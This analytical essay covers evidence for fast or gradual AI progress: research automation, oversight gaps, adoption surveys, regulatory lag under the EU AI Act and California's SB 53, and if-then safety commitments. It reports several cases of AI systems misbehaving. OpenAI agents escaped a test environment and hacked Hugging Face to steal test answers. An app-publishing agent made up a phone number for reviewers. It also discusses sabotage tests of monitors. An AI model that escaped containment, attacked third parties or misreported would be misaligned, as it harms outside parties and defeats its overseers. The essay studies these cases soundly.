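For example, someone who expects slow progress might point out that advanced models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, which suggests that their intelligence isn't very general. Someone who expects fast progress can reply that the models have poor software tools and that performance will catch up once the tools improve, which makes the weakness a reason to expect further gains.

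Someone who expects fast progress might cite the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. A skeptic can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only brings research to the next bottleneck sooner. If no bottleneck has appeared, either there isn't one or research hasn't reached it yet.

Cotra's reading of the METR assessment shows how the same problem could arise with much better data. AI progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. If each had contributed half, and training runs kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these equal weight, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the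 speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because new ideas get harder to find as research advances, Cotra's rough guess for the current figure is ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits Cotra's tenfold estimate, but METR distrusts this kind of self-report. If Cotra is right, AI has already made researchers ten times faster but has only doubled the pace of progress. A worried reader can emphasise the gain in researchers' speed, while a skeptic can emphasise the smaller effect on progress, which the Amdahl's law model would predict if computing power limits experiments. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

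One way to make the evidence more useful is to write down in advance what each model rules out:

| Model | What should happen as AI does more of the research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Progress keeps accelerating | Several new generations of models do more of the work, but progress gets no faster |
| Fizzle | Progress levels off early | Progress keeps accelerating long after AI does most of the work |
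| Amdahl's law | A few tasks that AI can't do limit the pace | AI takes over the tasks that skeptics had named as bottlenecks |
| Expanding pie | People move to new kinds of research work | Progress continues, but people find no new work that needs them |

The predictions also need dates, because a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can't be proven wrong. In July 2025, someone who blamed poor tools for agents' failures could have predicted that agents would handle ordinary computer work reliably by the end of 2026. The ShellBench results, in which agents left four in ten office tasks incomplete, would now count against that prediction. A skeptic could also name a task that is hard to specify, such as deciding which experiments a team should run next quarter, and say what they would conclude if AI did it as well as senior staff.

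Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, comes close to this. Its writer thought a fourfold gain very unlikely, but promised to radically shorten their timelines if they came to believe in one. In the essay, a fourfold gain means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI or burnout. Cotra's estimate would meet that condition, but it depends on an economic model, so anyone who rejects the model can still say the condition hasn't been met.

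A better prediction would use a quantity that an evaluator has already measured. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Someone who thinks limited computing power will prevent this could predict, for example, that Anthropic's index will still be growing at less than three times its old rate in October 2027. Testing this would require METR, or someone with similar access, to repeat the measurement and publish the result whatever it showed.

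### The oversight gap

A company may lose oversight of its own research even if progress never accelerates dramatically. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

Automation can narrow the gap because it can free researchers to spend more time checking results, and AI agents leave detailed logs that other systems can monitor continuously. It can also widen it, since agents produce more work to review, some of it hard for people to understand. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision.

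Anthropic's figures show how code review might shift from people to AI. If engineers merge eight times as much code but spend the same number of hours reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. The company now has Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed those bugs, so the checks add to human review, but most of the bugs would still have got through.

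Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of automation and its effects. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Companies could also instruct a model to sabotage experiments and count how often their monitors catch it, although this wouldn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted. The metrics are most useful together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased, that would be much more worrying than either change alone.

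Worsening oversight seems a more practical warning sign than a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because people can agree that it is happening without agreeing on where AI progress will end. Companies have begun to publish some of the relevant data. OpenAI's November disclosure, for instance, covers how its researchers divide their time and how its spending on agents compares with labour costs.

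However, the metrics have no defined danger level. Chan and colleagues track changes in how much oversight research needs, rather than the absolute amount, because people disagree about how much speed to give up for safety. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the metrics give no clear test for when automation has gone too far. Anthropic has published data on how well its staff can oversee AI agents and intervene in their work, but it has not said what result would make it limit the agents' use.

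## What would show that adoption is no longer gradual?

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends mostly on slow adoption outside AI companies. They expect new capabilities to take decades to change how organisations such as hospitals, banks and armies work, with the longest delays where mistakes could do serious harm. The premise would fail if new capabilities led to widespread consequential use within a few years, or if adoption no longer lagged in those high-risk settings. Fast adoption in AI companies' research departments wouldn't show this, because those companies use AI more heavily than almost anyone else.

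The historical evidence for the lag is decent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Hospitals that tried a more complex tool, made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, found that it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had looked accurate in Epic's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

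### Four things that people call adoption

Adoption figures can measure access (whether people have AI available), frequency (how often they use it), authority (what an AI system may do without a person's approval) or economic effect (the change in output, profits or jobs).

A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to an AI feature overnight by adding it to a product they already have, but they may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

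Even simple figures for access differ widely. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey in which 25.0% of US business establishments use AI. In August 2026, 49% of US employees told the polling company Gallup that their employer had integrated it. Part of the difference is probably because large employers adopt AI more often. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, gives 18% of firms for the previous winter, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

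The other three measures have comparable figures from a year earlier. Gallup's 2025 results come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), describes the McKinsey survey of 1,719 people that produced the company figures.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | Gallup |
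| Frequency: employees who use AI at least a few times a week | 23% | 32% | Gallup |
| Frequency: employees who use AI daily | 10% | 16% | Gallup |
| Authority (rough proxy): large companies scaling up AI agents | 27% | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Authority (rough proxy): smaller companies scaling up AI agents | 22% | 22% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Economic effect: respondents who credit AI with some of their company's operating profit | about 37% | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

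Most of this still fits gradual adoption. People mainly seem to be fitting AI into their existing jobs. In May, 65% of employees in organisations with AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Daily use is also concentrated in a few industries, at 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, compared with between 8% and 17% everywhere else.

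The growth in daily use is harder to interpret. Half of US employees will use AI daily in a little under six years if the share keeps rising by six percentage points a year, or in about two and a half years if it keeps growing by 60% a year. Either would be quick compared with the adoption of electricity, but daily use comes before the changes to organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest. Businesses have also adopted AI slightly faster than they expected, with the Census figure 2.3 percentage points above their forecast from six months earlier.

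The share of companies scaling agents is a poor proxy for how much authority agents have. McKinsey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, and a company that is "scaling" them has moved beyond pilots. But an agent that drafts a refund for someone to approve counts the same as one that pays it, so the 13-point rise at large companies could reflect a big transfer of authority or almost none.

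Profits and jobs are trailing indicators, and the job figures are also noisy. Lichtenberg reports that US employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October they blamed it for 1,265, the fewest of the year. A government that had promised to act on the May figure would have looked mistaken by October. The count also leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring, so a low number isn't very reassuring.

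### Why much more code has meant only a little more software

AI adoption has gone fastest in software, so if AI can change an industry quickly, the change should be visible there. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that the AI-written share of new US code rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% by about the start of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 129,134 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and estimated that 16–23% had adopted coding agents, which had been in general use for only a few months.

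In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how much of the extra work reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when private use of AI was less common. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use did not increase.

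Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, and in an invented case where the two count equally, output is:

Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

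A is the amount of code and H is the human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even if A became infinite, Y would reach only 1.26, so further improvements in code-writing would add almost nothing.

This is good evidence for gradual adoption, but it also shows how the premise could fail. The limit comes from human review, so it would disappear if companies let AI review and release its own work. The gain in releases is now a sixth of the gain in code changes. A quick rise in that fraction towards one would suggest that people were no longer the bottleneck, either because AI had become good enough to check itself or because nobody was checking. The study can't measure quality directly, and it leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where this change might happen first.

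### A capability score that rose sixteenfold

No adoption figure has risen as fast as the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

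This counts strongly against the premise that AI progress is slow. But it doesn't measure adoption, because the index doesn't count clients who hired an AI instead of a person. Clients also have to spend money to find out whether a particular piece of work is among the 41% or the 59%.

Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project. An AI attempt costs $10, and the client spends $100 worth of time checking it and hires the freelancer if it fails. The expected cost of trying AI first is:

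at a 2.5% success rate: 10 + 100 + 0.975 × 500 ≈ $598

at a 41.3% success rate: 10 + 100 + 0.587 × 500 ≈ $404

With these invented prices, AI is worth trying once it succeeds more than 22% of the time. Over 13 months, trying it went from losing money to saving almost a fifth. If the client's check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $20,000, AI would have to succeed about 84% of the time to be worth trying, assuming the freelancer makes no such mistakes.

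Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that adoption will be slowest where errors have serious consequences. But the example suggests that adoption needn't be smooth. Capability can improve steadily for years without changing what clients do, and then many of them can change at about the same time. The share of freelance projects that clients give to AI would be a better sign of such a shift than the index or a general survey.

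### Where mistakes are costly

Evidence that a high-stakes profession uses AI is often about its low-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from going further.

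Those figures are old, and there are some signs of faster change. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 39% of respondents from healthcare organisations said they had decided not to buy at least one software product because coding agents could build it in-house. Only technology companies had a higher share, at 41%. The survey had only 47 healthcare respondents, and the software may have been for scheduling rather than treatment. Still, the result suggests that AI-written code can enter a hospital without anyone deciding to let AI treat patients.

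Automated high-frequency trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, after which regulators introduced circuit breakers and other curbs on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as proof that society can regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. It is also a case where adoption outpaced the rules until something went wrong.

Armed forces may be the most important exception to gradual adoption. None of the surveys above reports military use separately, so an army could give AI a large role in choosing targets without changing any figure in the table. To judge whether that had happened, outsiders would need to know how many AI-proposed targets commanders approve in a day and how long a person spends examining each one.

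### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Surveys can detect a new use of AI only after people have adopted it. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) tries to detect new uses earlier. Its 17 researchers come from universities, government, non-profits and industry, and have a range of expectations about AI. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Greenblatt, who are more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, took part in conversations that informed the project.

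CRUX runs what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations. An agent gets one or a few tasks that would typically take a person days or weeks, and it works in the real world rather than in a closed test environment. People may step in when the agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a test meant to block bots, and they judge the result mainly by reading detailed logs of what the agent did. The aim is to find the most that agents can do under favourable conditions, because those abilities may soon be common.

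In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through a review by Apple's staff. It built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later.

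People intervened five times. Four were due to Apple's requirements or flaws in the experiment, and one was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it already had. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The finished app worked well, apart from a sound switch that did nothing.

The run cost about $1,000, but nearly all of that paid for checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Building and submitting the app cost $25. The team had also spent about eight hours and $50 on setup, which a spammer would need to do only once. Kapoor and colleagues took the result as a warning that app stores might soon receive thousands of automated submissions, and they told Apple four weeks before publishing.

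This is one successful run with a very simple app, so it can't show how often agents would succeed. As a warning, though, it has an advantage over most benchmarks because it shows who should prepare and for what. It also fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that a growing share of new apps in app marketplaces attract hardly any users. Cheap automated publishing could overwhelm app reviewers long before it visibly affected the economy.

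A later CRUX experiment had a less impressive result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget for running AI models unspent.

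Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their known position in the debate could have influenced the work. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly and would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in its core group. Including them would make the results more persuasive to people who expect agents to do well.

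### The first reckless user and the slowest careful one

Cotra's main objection to the premise is that it addresses the wrong question. AI will take a long time to replace every last job, because the most conservative users, in fields such as medicine and law, will delay it. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. In her conversation with Narayanan, she said they were almost switching between the logical quantifiers "there exists" and "for all". She thought harmful and illegitimate uses were especially likely to come early, since regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain them.

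Averages are almost useless for showing whether adoption is still gradual. Suppose that one in a thousand US establishments gave an AI agent control of its money and computer systems and stopped checking its work. The Census figure for AI use would stay at 25.0% because those establishments already count as users.

Narayanan replied by asking which harms she had in mind. In April 2025, he thought cybersecurity was in fairly good shape. He agreed that the world was badly prepared for pandemics, but said this would be true without AI and that it was unclear how much AI added to the danger. He wanted governments to spend heavily on such defences, and hoped that AI might make policymakers less complacent.

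He had also argued that if weak models spread widely, society can develop defences, much like an immune system, that improve gradually as the models do. Trying to keep AI locked up could be more dangerous, because if the barrier failed, people with no experience of weaker systems would face a powerful one.

Cotra described a future in which human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because every company that wants to compete must let AI make its decisions. Narayanan agreed that we are "definitely headed for that world", but he expected it to take decades and wasn't sure that it was a safety risk.

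His reply is strongest for harms that depend on something other than AI, such as laboratory materials that suppliers can screen, but it doesn't make the averages a good warning sign. The immune system also works only if people notice small failures and learn from them. The invented phone number in the App Store experiment did no harm, but Apple's reviewers let it through, and a team that was watching for mistakes missed it until a later review of the logs.

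The best deployment signal for settling the disagreement is how much consequential work the heaviest users let AI do unchecked. An evaluator could follow perhaps 50 of the most aggressive adopters, including software firms, trading firms and government agencies. For each, it would record what share of payments, software releases and changes to critical systems AI carries out without prior approval, and what share of those a person reviews afterwards. If the unapproved share doubled in a year while the reviewed share fell, adoption would no longer be gradual in the places that matter most to Cotra, whatever the national average was. If AI's authority to act without approval grew for several years while people kept reviewing its work and incidents stayed small, that would support Narayanan's view.

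Criminals won't join such a panel, so evidence about them has to come from the people they target. App stores can count automated submissions, DNA suppliers can count suspicious orders, and security firms can measure how much of an attack ran without a human operator. For ordinary businesses, the Census Bureau could start by adding one question on whether AI at the establishment can spend money or change records without anyone's approval.

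## How long does law take to answer a warning sign?

If the Census Bureau found that thousands of businesses were letting AI spend money without approval, the finding would protect nobody until someone acted on it. The premise that institutions adapt in time depends on how long that response takes.

Regulatory lag has six parts. Somebody has to notice a change in what AI can do, and enough people with power have to agree that it matters. Officials then draft a rule, and a legislature enacts it. The rule usually enters into force months or years later, and a regulator still has to enforce it. A warning sign gives lawmakers enough time only if

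time from sign to harm > noticing + agreeing + drafting + enacting + entry into force + enforcement

This sum can overstate the lag, because the parts may overlap and companies may comply before they have to. Legislators can also do some of the work before a sign appears, for instance by passing a law that takes effect automatically at a threshold. But a part may have to start again, as happened in California.

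### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. METR's trend implies that the best AI then had a time horizon of less than a minute. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect on different dates.

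| Date | What starts to apply | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines for their providers | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the other rules, and enforcement | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, added in 2026 | 5 years 7 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6 years 7 months |
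| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

The stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. The legal duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them by 16 months. According to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues, the amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the original start date.

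One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the Act. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

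By the time enforcement began in August 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at least about a thousand times the 2021 level. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

### California's two bills

California took less time, although its governor vetoed the first bill, SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and its successor, SB 53. The dates for SB 1047 come from a legal note by Maria Bustamante, and those for its successor come from Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *SB 53*.

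| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, from introduction to veto | 7 February to 29 September 2024 | 235 |
| Gap between the bills | 29 September 2024 to 7 January 2025 | 100 |
| SB 53, from introduction to signing | 7 January to 29 September 2025 | 265 |
| Signing to entry into force | 29 September 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| Total | | 694 |

Nearly half of the 23 months had passed before Wiener introduced the bill that became law. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with him that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but they evidently lost about a year because they disagreed about what to do. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the earlier bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He wanted a law based on evidence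 about where AI capabilities were heading.

In April 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes. Extrapolating back to February 2024 gives a horizon of about 12 minutes if it doubled every 4.3 months, or 27 minutes if it doubled every seven. When SB 53 took effect, the longest published estimate was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had therefore grown to somewhere between 11 and 26 times its original length while California was making its law.

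The 694 days don't include the time it takes to notice the danger or enforce the law. If METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was public by 10 November 2026, had started the same process, a law would take effect in early October 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone slows development, so on their forecast the law would come too late. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the big changes will take decades, it would come in plenty of time.

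Two cases can't establish a typical lag, and these two probably make it look too short, because both ended in a law and the comparison omits governments that never legislate. When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) said the state was filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact comprehensive AI policy.

### How much AI changes in the meantime

California's process took about two years. Over 24 months, the time horizon would grow by

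at a doubling time of 7 months: 2^(24/7) ≈ 11 times

at a doubling time of 4.3 months: 2^(24/4.3) ≈ 48 times

If lawmakers began drafting a law when the best AI could complete two-hour tasks, the best AI would be able to complete tasks of about 22 or 96 hours by the time the law took effect. A rule written for the earlier system might make little sense for the later one.

These figures measure how much AI changes during the lag, not how much danger increases. A model that completes tasks 48 times as long isn't 48 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, because danger also depends on what the tasks are, who can use the model, whether it follows instructions and how good society's defences are. A small gain in capability could let a model escape from a test environment, while a large one might only make it better at accounting. Safeguards may also improve over the same two years.

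The comparison is more useful for deciding how to write a law. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 4.3 and a legislature takes as long as before to act, it faces more than four times as much growth in that time. Provisions that depend on a particular level of capability will then go out of date sooner, so someone needs the authority to revise them without a new bill. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year, but the legislature still has to enact them.

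### The first big test of California's law

The Hugging Face attack tested the new law about six months after it took effect. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

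SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a deputy director at the governor's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. Wiener argues in Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

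Regulatory lag ends only when a binding rule addresses the change. If the change is that AI agents can break out of a test and attack a third party, the lag didn't end when SB 53 took effect, because the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Even the parts of the law that do apply aren't settled. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still discussed choices that California faced in implementing it.

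California responded using older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, about a sixth of the time California took to get from the first bill to a law in force.

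This is good evidence that existing law already covers much of what AI companies do. The California Attorney General's Office had said in 2025 that companies must comply with current law however fast AI develops. Using current law saves the time needed to draft a new law, enact it and bring it into force. Public nuisance law also lets a court order changes that prevent further harm, so the state doesn't have to wait for a second attack.

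However, a lawsuit only starts enforcement, and a court may reject the state's argument. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the case singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The penalties may also be small. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. At $2,500 per violation, the penalty would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants. A court could count violations in other ways, and an order to give up profits or change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

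The more serious limitation is that the attorney general acted after an attack. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, a harm that a company can recover from. Existing law seems well suited to dangers that cause small accidents first, but much less suited to a catastrophe that happens without any smaller accident before it.

### Will people ever agree that it is time to act?

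Agreement is the hardest of the six parts to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in 2017 that it would never come in time. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Five of eight groups of three real participants did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

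Yudkowsky thinks people in such groups are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows everyone else knows it is acceptable to leave. He expects no equivalent for AGI, because any sign short of AGI itself will be arguable. When a computer won at chess, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts are also poor at recognising how close they are to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky predicted that serious people would still be disagreeing in the last years or months before AGI.

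Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed that fear of embarrassment suppresses caution but rejected the rest of the account. Grace (2021) cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was ringing too, and the person sitting among actors still stayed put. She thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence and discussion gradually build up, helped by a few who are willing to look silly early on. Scientists' concern about the ozone layer grew this way. It led to a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

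Grace also observes that people build fire alarms. An alarm empties a school largely because someone in authority decided long beforehand that everyone must leave when it rings. The person who writes such a policy is far from any fire, so has no reason to worry about looking scared. People can get a similar effect by committing in advance to leave if the alarm goes off. Triggers for AI policy also rely on deciding the response in advance.

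Events in the second half of 2026 support Yudkowsky's view that people would disagree about warning signs. Before the Hugging Face attack, some security experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). But the attack was open to dispute. OpenAI had told the models to hack, so a skeptic could see a badly contained test, while a worried observer could emphasise that nobody had told them to attack another company. Even after METR's assessment and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Erdil and Kokotajlo still gave very different probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029. People who follow AI casually may notice even less. *Warning shots* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to spectators at a racetrack who can't tell a car going 150 miles per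 hour from one going 400.

Events so far support Grace's view that people would act without agreement. Patel and the AI Futures Project publicly revised their forecasts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Bonta could sue without a consensus about AGI because his office already had the authority.

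Yudkowsky could fairly reply that none of this amounts to leaving a burning building. Grace herself didn't think the gradual process was obviously up to the challenge. SB 53's reporting rule was the kind of alarm she recommends, built in advance and backed by the state, but it didn't go off because its threshold didn't cover the attack.

### When is delay healthy?

A slow legislature can avoid mistakes that a fast one would make. If the EU had enacted the Commission's proposal within a year, the AI Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models. In California, the year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 gave a group of experts time to write a report on how to regulate advanced AI. Newsom then signed SB 53, which drew on that report.

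Delay also gives opponents time to weaken a law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by contrast, considers the EU's AI Act excessive and argues that postponement gained time without fixing the law.

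A reasonable test of a delay is whether anyone uses it to answer a stated question by a stated date, and whether the resulting rule deals better with the danger that prompted it. California did well on the first part, because Newsom asked for evidence, the experts reported within nine months, and a law followed. It did worse on the second, because that law missed the first major incident. The EU had a legitimate reason to wait for standards, since companies would otherwise have had to meet requirements without an agreed way to prove compliance. But the Commission had requested the standards more than three years before the duties were due to start, and the standards bodies missed two deadlines, so the delay looks more like poor preparation than caution.

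California's next legislative session should be more revealing. The gap in the reporting rule has been known since August 2026, and the company responsible for the attack wants a stronger law, so disagreement is less of an excuse for inaction than it was in 2024. If legislators introduce an amendment in January 2027 and it follows SB 53's calendar, it will take effect on 1 January 2028, a little over 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure. By then the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 5 to 17. If the session ends without closing the gap, that would be strong evidence against the premise that institutions adapt in time.

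## What happens when the condition of an if-then commitment is met?

An AI company can respond to a warning sign faster than a legislature can, especially if it has already decided what to do. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain protections in place once an AI system has a given capability, and to delay the system if those protections aren't ready. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to judge whether a model met one of their conditions, and they usually couldn't be certain.

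### How the commitments work

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The condition is a tripwire capability, an AI ability that could lead to a catastrophe unless strong protections are in place. His main example is the ability to replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

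Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. An AI has the tripwire capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

Nobody can directly test whether an AI could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, because the test would involve making the weapon. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat service, find out which steps volunteers need most help with, and turn the conversations into quick automated tests. The cheapest option is to ask the AI questions about biology. An AI that answers badly probably can't guide an amateur through a whole project, but answering well doesn't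 show that an AI can. Because most tests are easier than the real task, Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer, so that the company acts when results suggest the tripwire is close.

The company must then reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice, including through jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. If the company can't do both, it shouldn't deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

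In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) considers which capabilities should serve as tripwires. Each should be a capability that could plausibly lead to harm, might emerge fairly soon, and would require protections that are hard to put in place. It should also carry a real possibility of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates include helping a state develop far more damaging weapons, finding software vulnerabilities much faster, and automating AI research.

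Karnofsky also wanted a "limit eval" for each tripwire, meaning the hardest test anyone could run in practice. For weapons advice, the AI might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. An AI that passed might still lack the tripwire capability, but no practical test could show this. The company should therefore act on the assumption that the danger may be real.

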